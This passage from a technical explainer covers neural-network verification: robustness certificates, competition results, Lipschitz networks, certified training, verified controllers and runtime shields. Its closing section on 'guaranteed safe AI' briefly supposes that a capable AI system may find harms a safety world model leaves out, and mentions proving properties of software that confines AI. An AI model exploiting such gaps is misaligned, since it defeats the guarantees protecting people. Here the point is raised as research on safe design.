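3. Their sum lies in [0, 2].

This result is sound, because f(x) never leaves the range. But the sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. The method treats the two terms as unrelated, although both depend on x. Interval bounds would therefore fail to prove a claim that f(x) never exceeds 1.5. In a deep network, each layer can add an error of this kind to the errors of the layers before it.

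Splitting the range solves the problem here. For x in [−1, 0], the first term is zero and the second lies in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], the first lies in [0, 1] and the second is zero. Both halves give the exact range, [0, 1]. This method is called branch and bound, and at worst it again leads to an enormous number of cases.

A verifier can also bound each ReLU from above by a linear function of x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two bounds, x cancels and the upper bound is 1. This method takes more computation than interval bounds but much less than working through the cases.

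### The state of the art in 2026

Research groups compare their verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a claim about it and a time limit. A verifier had to prove the claim or supply a counterexample. It earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and lost none for running out of time.

| Verifier | Tasks solved | Claims proved | Counterexamples | Wrong or invalid answers |
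|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also came first in 2025. Two people at Stony Brook University entered vibecheck, which they had created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second, ahead of tools that research groups had developed for years, and gave no wrong answers. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and uses straight-line bounds but never splits a range. It found most of the counterexamples but proved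 only about a quarter as many claims as α,β-CROWN.

A network's size doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The competition includes 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 neurons. Some proofs took days when researchers first tried to verify these networks. Three tools now settle all 186 claims, each within about two minutes. The winner also proved all 18 claims about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. But it solved only 80% of the tasks for two classifiers with under four million parameters each, and 62% for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000.

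Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 claims about those transformers as proved, 77 more than the winner. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools, because its designers removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples. A tool that always answered "robust" would also have scored 200. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

The SoundnessBench benchmark tests for such errors by including counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. The winner made its only mistake on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT made eight. The organisers eventually want verifiers to supply a proof with each positive answer, as the solver Sundance does for software, so that a separate program can check it.

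### A guarantee from one number

A certificate based on the Lipschitz constant needs no search. This constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If a network's constant is 1, moving the input by 0.3 moves the output by at most 0.3. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all pixel values.

Suppose a network with constant 1 scores every class and chooses the one with the highest score. For some picture, "cat" leads "dog" by 1.0, and all other classes are further behind. How far must the picture change before "dog" wins?

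1. If the picture moves by a distance r, the whole list of scores moves by at most r.
2. For "dog" to catch up, the lead of 1.0 has to disappear. If the score for "cat" falls by a and the score for "dog" rises by b, then a + b must be at least 1.
3. These two changes alone move the list of scores by √(a² + b²). For a given sum, this is smallest when a and b are equal. With a = b = 1/2, it is √(1/4 + 1/4) = 1/√2, or about 0.71.
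4. So r must be at least 0.71, and no smaller change can alter the answer.

The same argument works for any lead and any Lipschitz constant L:

certified distance = lead / (L × √2)

A single run of the network gives the lead, so the certificate takes little computation once L is known. This is consistent with the result that exact checking is hard, because the certificate gives only a lower limit on the distance to the nearest picture that changes the answer. That picture may be much further away.

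Randomised smoothing can certify an ordinary network even when its Lipschitz constant is unknown. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input image and takes a majority vote. The guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and each answer requires many runs.

### Why the bound works layer by layer

If one layer magnifies changes by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together magnify them by at most 6. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove the general rule for a function f followed by g:

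Lip(g after f) ≤ Lip(g) × Lip(f)

A designer who knows the Lipschitz constant of every layer can bound the constant of the whole network, however many layers it has. If every layer has a constant of 1, the network's constant is at most 1. Similarly, a compiler can accept a function call by comparing the types of the function and its arguments, without examining the function's body.

Almost any feed-forward network has some Lipschitz constant, but for ordinary networks, multiplying the layers' constants usually gives a bound too large to be useful. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each would give a bound of about a million, and a lead of 1.0 for the top class's score would then certify the prediction only against input changes of less than a millionth.

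The true constant may be much smaller than the product. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so their product is 4. But together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is too large because the layers stretch different directions. A designer can avoid this by using layers that don't stretch any direction.

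Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix has this property. Such a matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves all distances. If W is orthogonal, then WᵀW is the identity matrix, and for any vector v:

‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = vᵀv = ‖v‖²

The absolute value function also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because removing the signs of two numbers never moves them further apart. ReLU has the same constant but replaces every negative number with zero, which can make very different inputs identical. After many such layers, little of the original difference may remain, and the network then can't score its chosen answer far above the others. Designers of these networks therefore often prefer functions that keep the size of each number.

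### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used these ideas to build classifiers with up to two billion parameters. Most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million. A LipNeXt network consists mainly of identical blocks, and each block works on a grid of positions with a list of features at each one:

1. An orthogonal matrix mixes the features at each position.
2. The block moves some of the features one position left, right, up or down and leaves the rest in place.
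3. It applies the reverse of the first matrix, followed by another orthogonal matrix.
4. It takes the absolute value of some of the features.

The second step replaces convolution, which is the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels and calculates a weighted sum over a small area. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if exactly one of its weights is non-zero, and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and possibly changes its sign. They therefore shift the features directly, which needs no weights. Features that leave the grid on one side return on the other, because filling the gap with zeros would not preserve distances.

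The main difficulty is keeping the matrices orthogonal during training. An ordinary training step subtracts a small correction from each weight, and the result is no longer orthogonal. In many earlier designs, the network learned an unrestricted matrix and converted it into an orthogonal one at every step, which is slow. LipNeXt instead multiplies the current matrix X by a small rotation:

new X = X × exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

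Here I is the identity matrix, and A is a correction that satisfies Aᵀ = −A, which guarantees that exp(A) is orthogonal. Large networks train with small steps, so A is usually small and the first three to five terms of the sum are accurate enough. Small errors still build up, so after each pass through the training data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly and whose labels are certified not to change when the picture is altered by up to the stated distance.

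| Test data | Parameters | Distance | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 108/255 | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic training pictures | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic training pictures | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
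| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These distances are small. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so a distance of 36/255 allows one colour value of one pixel to change by 36 steps. If the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, each can change by only about two thirds of a step.

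The two-billion-parameter networks had higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than the earlier networks in the comparison at both distances. At a distance of 1, the best previous result was 14.2%. At 36/255, BRONet, an earlier design with 86 million parameters, had reached 37.6%. With synthetic training pictures, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet, BRONet had reached 40.7%, only half a point below LipNeXt.

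When Hu and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 network from 64 million to 256 million parameters without adding data, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding synthetic images largely solved the problem. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening the network kept improving certified accuracy, but adding layers beyond 64 did not.

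The certificate assumes exactly orthogonal matrices and exact arithmetic, and a network trained with 16-bit numbers has neither.

### What the guarantee costs

Ordinary networks are much more accurate than those built to carry a guarantee. Many standard designs label about 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the best exceed 99%. On ImageNet, the widely used ResNet-50 reaches at least 76% with about 25 million parameters, and the best networks exceed 90%. The largest LipNeXt reaches 57% with 80 times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

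On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy from building in a guarantee has become fairly small. With synthetic training pictures, LipNeXt is only a few points less accurate than a standard network, and it can certify a correct answer for four pictures in five at the smallest distance. On ImageNet, the loss is at least 19 points, which would rule out most practical uses. The loss also depends on how strong a guarantee the designer wants. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for distances of 36/255 and 1, and the network for a distance of 1 was 16 points less accurate.

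Part of this loss may be unavoidable. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can't give very different scores to two pictures that are close together. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are only 0.5 apart, no network can label both correctly and certify a distance of 0.3 for each, because the two certified regions would overlap. But real photographs of different things are usually much further apart than the certified distances, so most of the loss probably comes from the restrictions on the layers and the difficulty of training such networks.

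### Certified training

A designer can also keep an ordinary architecture and train its weights so that a verifier succeeds more often. Standard training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Certified training reduces an upper limit on the loss over all small changes to each training picture. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It replaces each pixel value with a range, such as the original value plus or minus 2/255.
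2. It carries these ranges through the network with interval bounds.
3. It calculates the loss for the worst scores the bounds allow, with the correct class as low and the others as high as possible.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce this loss.

Training therefore penalises weights that make the bounds too wide, even if the network's real answers are robust. A network containing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) would have a higher loss than one that computed the same function in a form that gave tighter interval bounds. This resembles a Dafny programmer rewriting correct code because the solver can't prove it correct, except that training does the rewriting. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) remark in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that interval bounds currently give the best results in training, even though they are relatively loose.

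Training on the worst case alone damages accuracy, so most methods combine two losses:

loss = α × (worst-case loss from the bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss on an attacked picture)

The attacked picture is the original with the most harmful small change that a quick search can find. A larger α gives more provable robustness and usually lower accuracy. SABR instead applies the bounds to a smaller region around the attacked picture. SABR's loss is not a sound limit, because it ignores part of the original region. This doesn't affect the final guarantee, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

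Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained in this way. CNN-7 is a convolutional architecture researchers commonly use for such comparisons. A distance of 2/255 here means that all pixel values may change at the same time, each by up to two steps.

| Test data and distance | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
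| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

These percentages are hard to compare with LipNeXt's because the two distances measure different things. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by two steps gives a Euclidean distance of about 111/255, slightly more than the largest distance in LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results. But LipNeXt's smallest distance allows a single value to change by 36 steps, which is far outside the limit of 2/255.

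The last column shows a practical disadvantage of certified training. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each picture, and for the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 it still could not decide one case in seven. A Lipschitz network produces a certificate in a single run, so it could certify each answer while in use.

### The trade-off curves

Since α can be set to favour either accuracy or certified accuracy, a single result is a poor measure of a training method. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared the methods by their curves of accuracy against certified accuracy. They ran 300 trials of each method with different settings and kept a trial only if no other was better on one measure without being worse on the other.

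Nearly all previously published results lay below the new curves, so many earlier comparisons partly reflected how carefully researchers had chosen their settings. One older method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost six points. No method was best everywhere, but at small distances SABR tended to give the highest accuracy, while the combined loss above gave the strongest guarantees.

At a distance of 8/255, progress has largely stalled, and the original interval method was still among the best when accuracy mattered most. Even the new curves are too optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of using the test pictures to choose settings. When they repeated the search for CIFAR-10 with separate pictures, every curve was worse. Published certified accuracies in this field therefore probably overstate how well the networks would do on new pictures.

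### TorchLean

A certificate applies to a mathematical description of a network, which may differ from the program that runs. Researchers usually train a network in PyTorch, a Python library, export it to the ONNX file format, and give that file to a verifier. Each conversion can introduce a mismatch, for example in how the program treats the edges of an image.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by defining the network in Lean, where people can run the definition and prove theorems about it. Networks store their data in tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. In PyTorch, a tensor's shape is known only when the program runs. TorchLean makes the shape part of the type, as `Vec` does with a list's length. If one layer produces 128 numbers and the next takes 64, the program doesn't compile. This prevents one of the most common errors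 in machine-learning code.

The definition of a network leaves open what kind of number it uses. A linear layer calculates each output i as

bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

The same definition of a network can be used with different kinds of numbers, so nobody has to write a second version for the verifier. It is a function people can prove theorems about when the numbers are exact reals, a program that runs when they are 32-bit numbers, and a way to calculate interval bounds when they are ranges. For example, one definition of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives 0.5 for the number 0.5 and [0, 2] for the range [−1, 1].

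The 32-bit version matters because computers round the results of arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. TorchLean defines the rounding rules in Lean, so a proof can take them into account.

Large searches still need a fast outside verifier such as α,β-CROWN. TorchLean can take the verifier's bounds as a certificate and check them against the Lean definition, so a mistake in the verifier should lead to a rejected certificate instead of a false theorem. George and colleagues also proved that TorchLean's method for calculating gradients, which training depends on, is correct for the programs it supports, as long as the derivative of each basic operation is correct.

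Anyone using TorchLean still has to trust Lean's kernel and the hardware. Fast training and inference also rely on unverified GPU code. TorchLean marks where this code begins, but doesn't prove that it matches the Lean definition. Lean itself has had such a mismatch, between the logical and compiled versions of a text function. Some functions, such as exponentials, may also need bounds from an outside library. Results about a network imported from PyTorch also depend on the import being correct.

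### VNN-LIB 2.0

Verifiers also need a common language for the claims they check. Most use VNN-LIB, whose first version had no precise grammar or meaning, so different tools accepted slightly different files. It also allowed only one network per claim and didn't specify whether numbers were exact or rounded. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, present a version that fixes these problems. Apart from a line with the version number, the claim that f(x) never exceeds 1 for x between −1 and 1 looks like this:

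```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

The last line negates the claim because the file describes a counterexample, as do the formulas that software verifiers send to an SMT solver.

Roy and colleagues checked the language's definition in the proof assistant Agda. They couldn't give every claim a complete meaning because ONNX has no formal definition of what its networks calculate, so they listed what such a definition must provide and built the language on those requirements. Every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version in the new language. One of the new benchmarks in the smaller extended track consists entirely of claims about how a collision-avoidance network's output changes as an input increases, which earlier files could not express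 directly. Of the five tools run on it, four refuted all 50 claims.

### A stable answer can be wrong

A robustness certificate guarantees that a network's answer won't change for similar inputs, but the answer may still be wrong. If a network labels a cat as a dog, the certificate may guarantee the same wrong label for every similar picture. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because the test pictures have known labels. In use, the correct labels aren't known, so users can't tell a certified mistake from a certified correct answer.

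The distance also has to match what people mean by a small change. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture has vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. If the picture moves sideways by one pixel, every value changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The Euclidean distance between the two pictures is about 55, far more than any certificate covers, yet a person would hardly notice the change.

Some benchmarks use more realistic changes, but proofs about them are harder to get. One covers every picture a camera in a room could take if it moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, so a proof covers only the slants that this network can produce.

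### Distance between sentences

Robustness is much harder to guarantee for language, because a sentence can't be changed by a tiny amount. Replacing one word can preserve the meaning or reverse it. Attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate words to each other, also has no simple Lipschitz bound, so designers can't add it directly to a network like LipNeXt.

A benchmark called safeNLP shows what researchers can do instead. One of its tasks is to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, because the law may require an honest answer. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The designers of the benchmark built each claim as follows:

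1. They took a sentence from the class the network has to recognise.
2. They produced variations with the same meaning by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. They converted all the variations into lists of numbers.
4. They found the smallest range for each of the 30 numbers that includes every variation.

The verifier must then prove that the small network gives the right class for every combination of numbers within these ranges. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 claims, showing that 418 were true and 662 were false.

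It is hard to know what either result means for real sentences. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof covers the variations the designers generated, but its ranges could exclude another wording of the same question and include a sentence with a different meaning. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the much larger language model that produces the numbers.

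## Learned controllers written as programs or decision trees

A controller repeatedly reads the state of a machine or a game and chooses the next action. Each action affects what the controller has to deal with next, so a certificate that covers only one answer, such as a robustness certificate for an image classifier, is not enough. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a controller can be robust at every step and still cause an accident, because small errors build up. A proof about a whole run also has to cover the controller's surroundings.

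Such proofs are easier if the controller is short. In the cart-pole problem, a standard test, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, give a learned controller that achieves the maximum score:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle - 2.3*rotation > 0:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

A verifier has only two cases to consider at each step. Most methods for producing controllers written as programs or decision trees first train a neural network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network to earn more reward. They then use the network as a teacher for a simpler controller, which is a form of distillation.

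### VIPER: copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a set of nested comparisons, such as whether the pole's angle exceeds 0.02, and each path through them ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER for training such trees:

1. Let the network control the system, and record each state with the network's action.
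2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Let the tree control the system, and record each state it reaches with the action the network would have chosen there.
4. Add these records to the others, train a new tree, and repeat.
5. Keep the best tree.

Step 3 is necessary because the tree's mistakes lead it to states that the network would rarely reach, and the tree needs examples of how to recover from there.

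VIPER also concentrates on states where a mistake is expensive. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward the network can expect after action a in state s. Each state then has this weight:

weight(s) = Q(s, the network's action) − the lowest Q(s, a) of any action

If the pole is nearly upright and the two possible pushes lead to expected rewards of 98 and 97, the state's weight is the difference, 1. If the pole is about to fall and the expected rewards are 90 and 2, the weight is 88, so this second state appears 88 times as often as the first in the training data.

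Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to show that counting how often a controller differs from the ideal one is not enough to judge it. The best reward is behind a side door one step before the left end, and a slightly smaller reward is at the right end. The ideal controller goes left and takes the door. A controller that always goes left differs from it only at the door but earns nothing. One that always goes right differs from it almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum reward.

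VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly with these weights, while an earlier method without them needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still do not perform as well as possible for their size.

The strongest proof was about a simplified Pong, where a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Like a loop invariant, this claim covers a game of any length, because it applies again after each return. The tree has 31 nodes and divides the possible states into regions with one action each. Within each region the ball and paddle move according to linear rules, so the solver Z3 can check many steps of play as one formula.

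The decision tree had played perfectly in tests, but the Z3 solver found that when the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. After the researchers added one comparison at the top of the tree, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

The other results were weaker. Nobody had a mathematical model of the real Atari game, so Bastani and colleagues measured only how far the inputs could change at five states before the tree chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state for the tree, while the same check on a network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and did not finish within an hour for the fifth. For cart-pole, they used a linear approximation of its motion to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. They also trained a tree of 9,757 nodes to control a simulated running robot.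 The tree scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189, but they proved nothing about it.

### PIRL: searching a small programming language

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to guide a search for programs that drive a simulated racing car. Their method, PIRL, starts from a small language with arithmetic, conditions and access to recent sensor readings. A person then supplies a sketch, a template that limits the programs further. For the car, the sketch allowed `if` statements that choose between PID controllers, which are standard engineering formulas that correct for the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

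The search tries variations of the current program, adjusts their numbers, and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's. It then runs this program for a lap, adds the new situations and the network's actions in them to its data, and repeats until the reward stops improving. Without the sketch or the added situations, the search found no program in 12 hours that could finish a race.

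One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. In simplified notation, it looks like this:

```
target = 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre, else 0.40
error  = target - engine_speed
accelerate = 3.97 * error
           + 0.01 * (sum of the last five errors)
           + 48.79 * (previous engine_speed - engine_speed)
```

The program uses two of the car's 29 sensors. An engineer can read it and predict the effect of changing a number, which is impossible with a network whose three largest layers have 600 neurons each.

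The programs were slower than the network. They took 61.6 seconds to complete a lap on the easier track, compared with the network's 54.3, and 159 seconds on the harder one, compared with 110. But on four tracks not used in training, the programs always finished, while the network crashed every time. More cautious driving may explain part of this difference, since the programs also steered much more gently.

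Verma and colleagues proved only modest properties. For example, if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They also proved limits on the steering and acceleration commands, but the simulator already enforces tighter ones. They did not prove that the car stays on the track, which would have required a model of how the car moves.

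### The distillation gap

A simple controller often performs worse than the network it imitates, and researchers call this difference the distillation gap. Hu and colleagues measured it on five standard tasks. They also used their method, DiPRL, to train programs without a network to imitate. The trees and programs had a maximum depth of six, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Network | VIPER tree | DiPRL program |
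|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot, swinging up a jointed arm | −62.6 | −67.8 | −79.9 |
| Mountain car, rocking out of a valley | −98.6 | −97.1 | −110.8 |
| DoorKey, fetching a key to open a door | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Lunar lander | 283 | 164 | 260 |

VIPER loses little on the first three tasks but a lot on the last two, where the program trained directly does much better. Each figure is an average of only three training runs.

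Training a program directly is difficult because gradient methods need quantities that change smoothly, while a program either contains an `if` statement or does not. An earlier method trained a weighted mixture of many programs, picked the most likely one at the end and discarded the rest. In a task where a four-legged robot crosses a maze, this reduced the score from 363 to −506, and further training raised it only to −224. DiPRL avoids the sudden loss by adding a penalty based on entropy during training:

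H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each candidate program. H is large when the probability is spread over many candidates and zero when one candidate has all of it, so the penalty gradually forces the choice of a single candidate while the rest of the program can still adapt. DiPRL's final program scored 220 in the maze.

### Failures that high scores hide

A short controller with a nearly perfect score can still be unsafe. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined six tree-based controllers for cart-pole, three of them from VIPER. All six averaged at least 490 out of 500 points in 30 trial runs and passed the ten-step check from 2018. But none could be proved safe for 200 steps, and one could be proved safe for only 27. Two of the VIPER trees failed before step 200 in actual runs. One of these failed from just 12 of 100 million random starting states, so even a thousand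 test runs would almost certainly miss the problem.

Their verifier uses the same kind of interval bounds as verifiers for networks. It starts with a box, which consists of a range for each of the four quantities that describe the cart and pole. The tree's comparisons split the box into pieces, each with a single action. The verifier bounds the states reachable from each piece one step later, checks that those bounds contain no unsafe state, and repeats. The number of pieces grows with every step, so the verifier often runs out of memory.

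VESPA also uses failed proofs for training. It traces each unsafe box back to an earlier point in the run and starts half of the new training runs there. For cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 64 to at least 93, though the average score fell from 496 to 423. Further training without these counterexamples reached at least 85 steps, so ordinary retraining accounts for most of the improvement. For mountain car, 53 of 60 attempts with counterexamples produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position, compared with 46 without them.

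### When the network stays in use

Some researchers distil a network into a decision tree only for verification, and keep using the network as the controller. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) does this for five simulated drones that exchange messages while they look for three targets on a grid. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of decisions. This high agreement depended on 50 informative inputs that the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. With the drones' raw observations, agreement was 78.2%.

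They then used a model checker, a program that calculates what can happen in every possible run of a mathematical model. Sixteen of the 18 required properties held. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. In one of the two failures, the drones captured all three targets in 43.8% of runs, below the required 50%.

None of this is a proof about the networks. A run lasts up to 200 steps, so a disagreement rate of 2.1% amounts to about four different decisions per run, and any of them could cause a collision. Farooq and Iqbal's worst-case bound adds these disagreements to the tree's collision probability:

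0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.203

A probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. The networks were therefore tested in 10,000 simulated runs, and collisions occurred in 0.2% of them. This is encouraging, but it is a test result and not a proof. The result for the trees is not a strict proof either, because the model estimates the behaviour of neighbouring drones from 1,000 simulated runs.

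The simplified Pong tree had a flaw that the network did not share. A network can also have a flaw that its tree lacks, in which case a correct proof about the tree would give false confidence in the network. Ruling this out requires a proof that the two agree on every input. Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, proved this kind of agreement for small networks that learn rules about family trees and graphs, such as who is whose grandparent. In 74 of 100 main attempts, they extracted a formula from the network and proved that it matches both the network and the intended rule on all permitted inputs, assuming exact arithmetic. These networks are far simpler than most controllers.

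It is usually easier to deploy the tree and discard the network. The proof then applies to the controller that runs, and the network no longer has to be trusted. However, the tree may perform worse than the network it was distilled from (the distillation gap). The proof also depends on the code that calculates the tree's inputs and on the model of the controller's environment.

### A verified guard around an unverified controller

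A team that needs the network's full performance can keep the network and check its actions as it runs. In shielding, a small verified guard replaces any action that could lead to an unsafe state. The simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other engineers developed in the 1990s, instead switches to a simple backup controller when the system approaches a dangerous state and can switch back later.

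Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle. If its speed is v and its brakes can slow it by b metres per second every second, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second with b = 5, that is 40 metres. Suppose the network wants to accelerate by 2 metres per second squared, and the guard checks ten times per second:

1. By the next check, the car will have travelled 2.01 metres and reached 20.2 metres per second.
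2. It will then need 20.2²/10, or about 40.8 metres, to stop.
3. The guard allows the acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 metres away. Otherwise it brakes.

If the car can stop in time now, this rule ensures that it can still stop in time at the next check, so it never hits the obstacle. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so the team can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof.

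The guard depends on three kinds of information about the world. The first is the current speed and distance, or at least how wrong the measurements could be. The second is how the car responds to its controls. If the road is wet and b is really 2.5, the car needs 80 metres to stop, and it can crash even though the proof contains no mistake. The third is a safe fallback from every state the guard allows. For a car, the fallback is usually to stop, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

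Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods move the work of verification elsewhere instead of removing it, and note that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly on small problems with a limited number of distinct states. Engineers must also keep the guard running for as long as they use the controller, whereas a verified tree needs only one proof. A cautious guard may override the network so often that most of the network's performance is lost. The guard guarantees only that the car avoids the obstacle, not that it moves at all.

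### Controllers written by language models

A language model can write a controller as ordinary code from a description of the task. Because the code is not distilled from a teacher, there is no distillation gap. A team can verify the code with the same tools as any other program. If the proof fails, the team can give the verifier's counterexample to the language model.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) tested a similar loop in which language models wrote the weights of small neural networks instead of code. Each language model received a formal description of the task and a requirement, such as reaching a goal without a collision. A model checker then calculated the probability that the network met the requirement. In all 18 runs, with two language models and three tasks, the first version was already as good as any controller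 could be.

In a further test, the controller also had to maintain a fuel reserve. One language model corrected its network using a list of optimal actions, which raised the network's agreement with the list to 98.4%, but the corrected network no longer met the fuel requirement. As with trees, a network's high agreement with a good controller does not guarantee safety. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the network met the requirement again.

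These tasks were small enough for a model checker to explore, and the language models received a correct formal description of each. For a real machine, somebody has to write that description. A language model could write it, but no proof can then establish that the description matches reality.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and other researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a much more ambitious version of this approach, which they called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

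- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The car's guard is a small example. Its world model is the formula for stopping distance, its specification is that the car never hits the obstacle, and its proof takes a few lines. The proposal is to do the same for AI systems that plan, write software or control infrastructure.

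The British research agency ARIA launched a £59 million programme along these lines, called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director. Some later work has a narrower aim, such as proving properties of the software that confines an AI system.

The main objection is that a proof is only as reliable as its model of the world. Engineers understand how brakes work, but nobody has an accurate mathematical model of how people respond to advice or how a new molecule affects the human body. If the model leaves out a way of causing harm, the system can cause that harm without violating the theorem. A capable system that searches for effective plans may be especially likely to find such gaps.

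Supporters reply that a world model can include a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen. For example, a guard that assumes b could be as low as 2.5 is safe on the wet road too, but it makes the car keep twice the distance in dry weather. For a complex system, allowing for everything that might happen could rule out almost every useful action.

They also suggest comparing the model's predictions with what happens and switching to a safe fallback when the two differ. This works if the difference shows up early enough. A car can detect weak braking while it still has room to stop, but the harm from bad advice may appear only months later.

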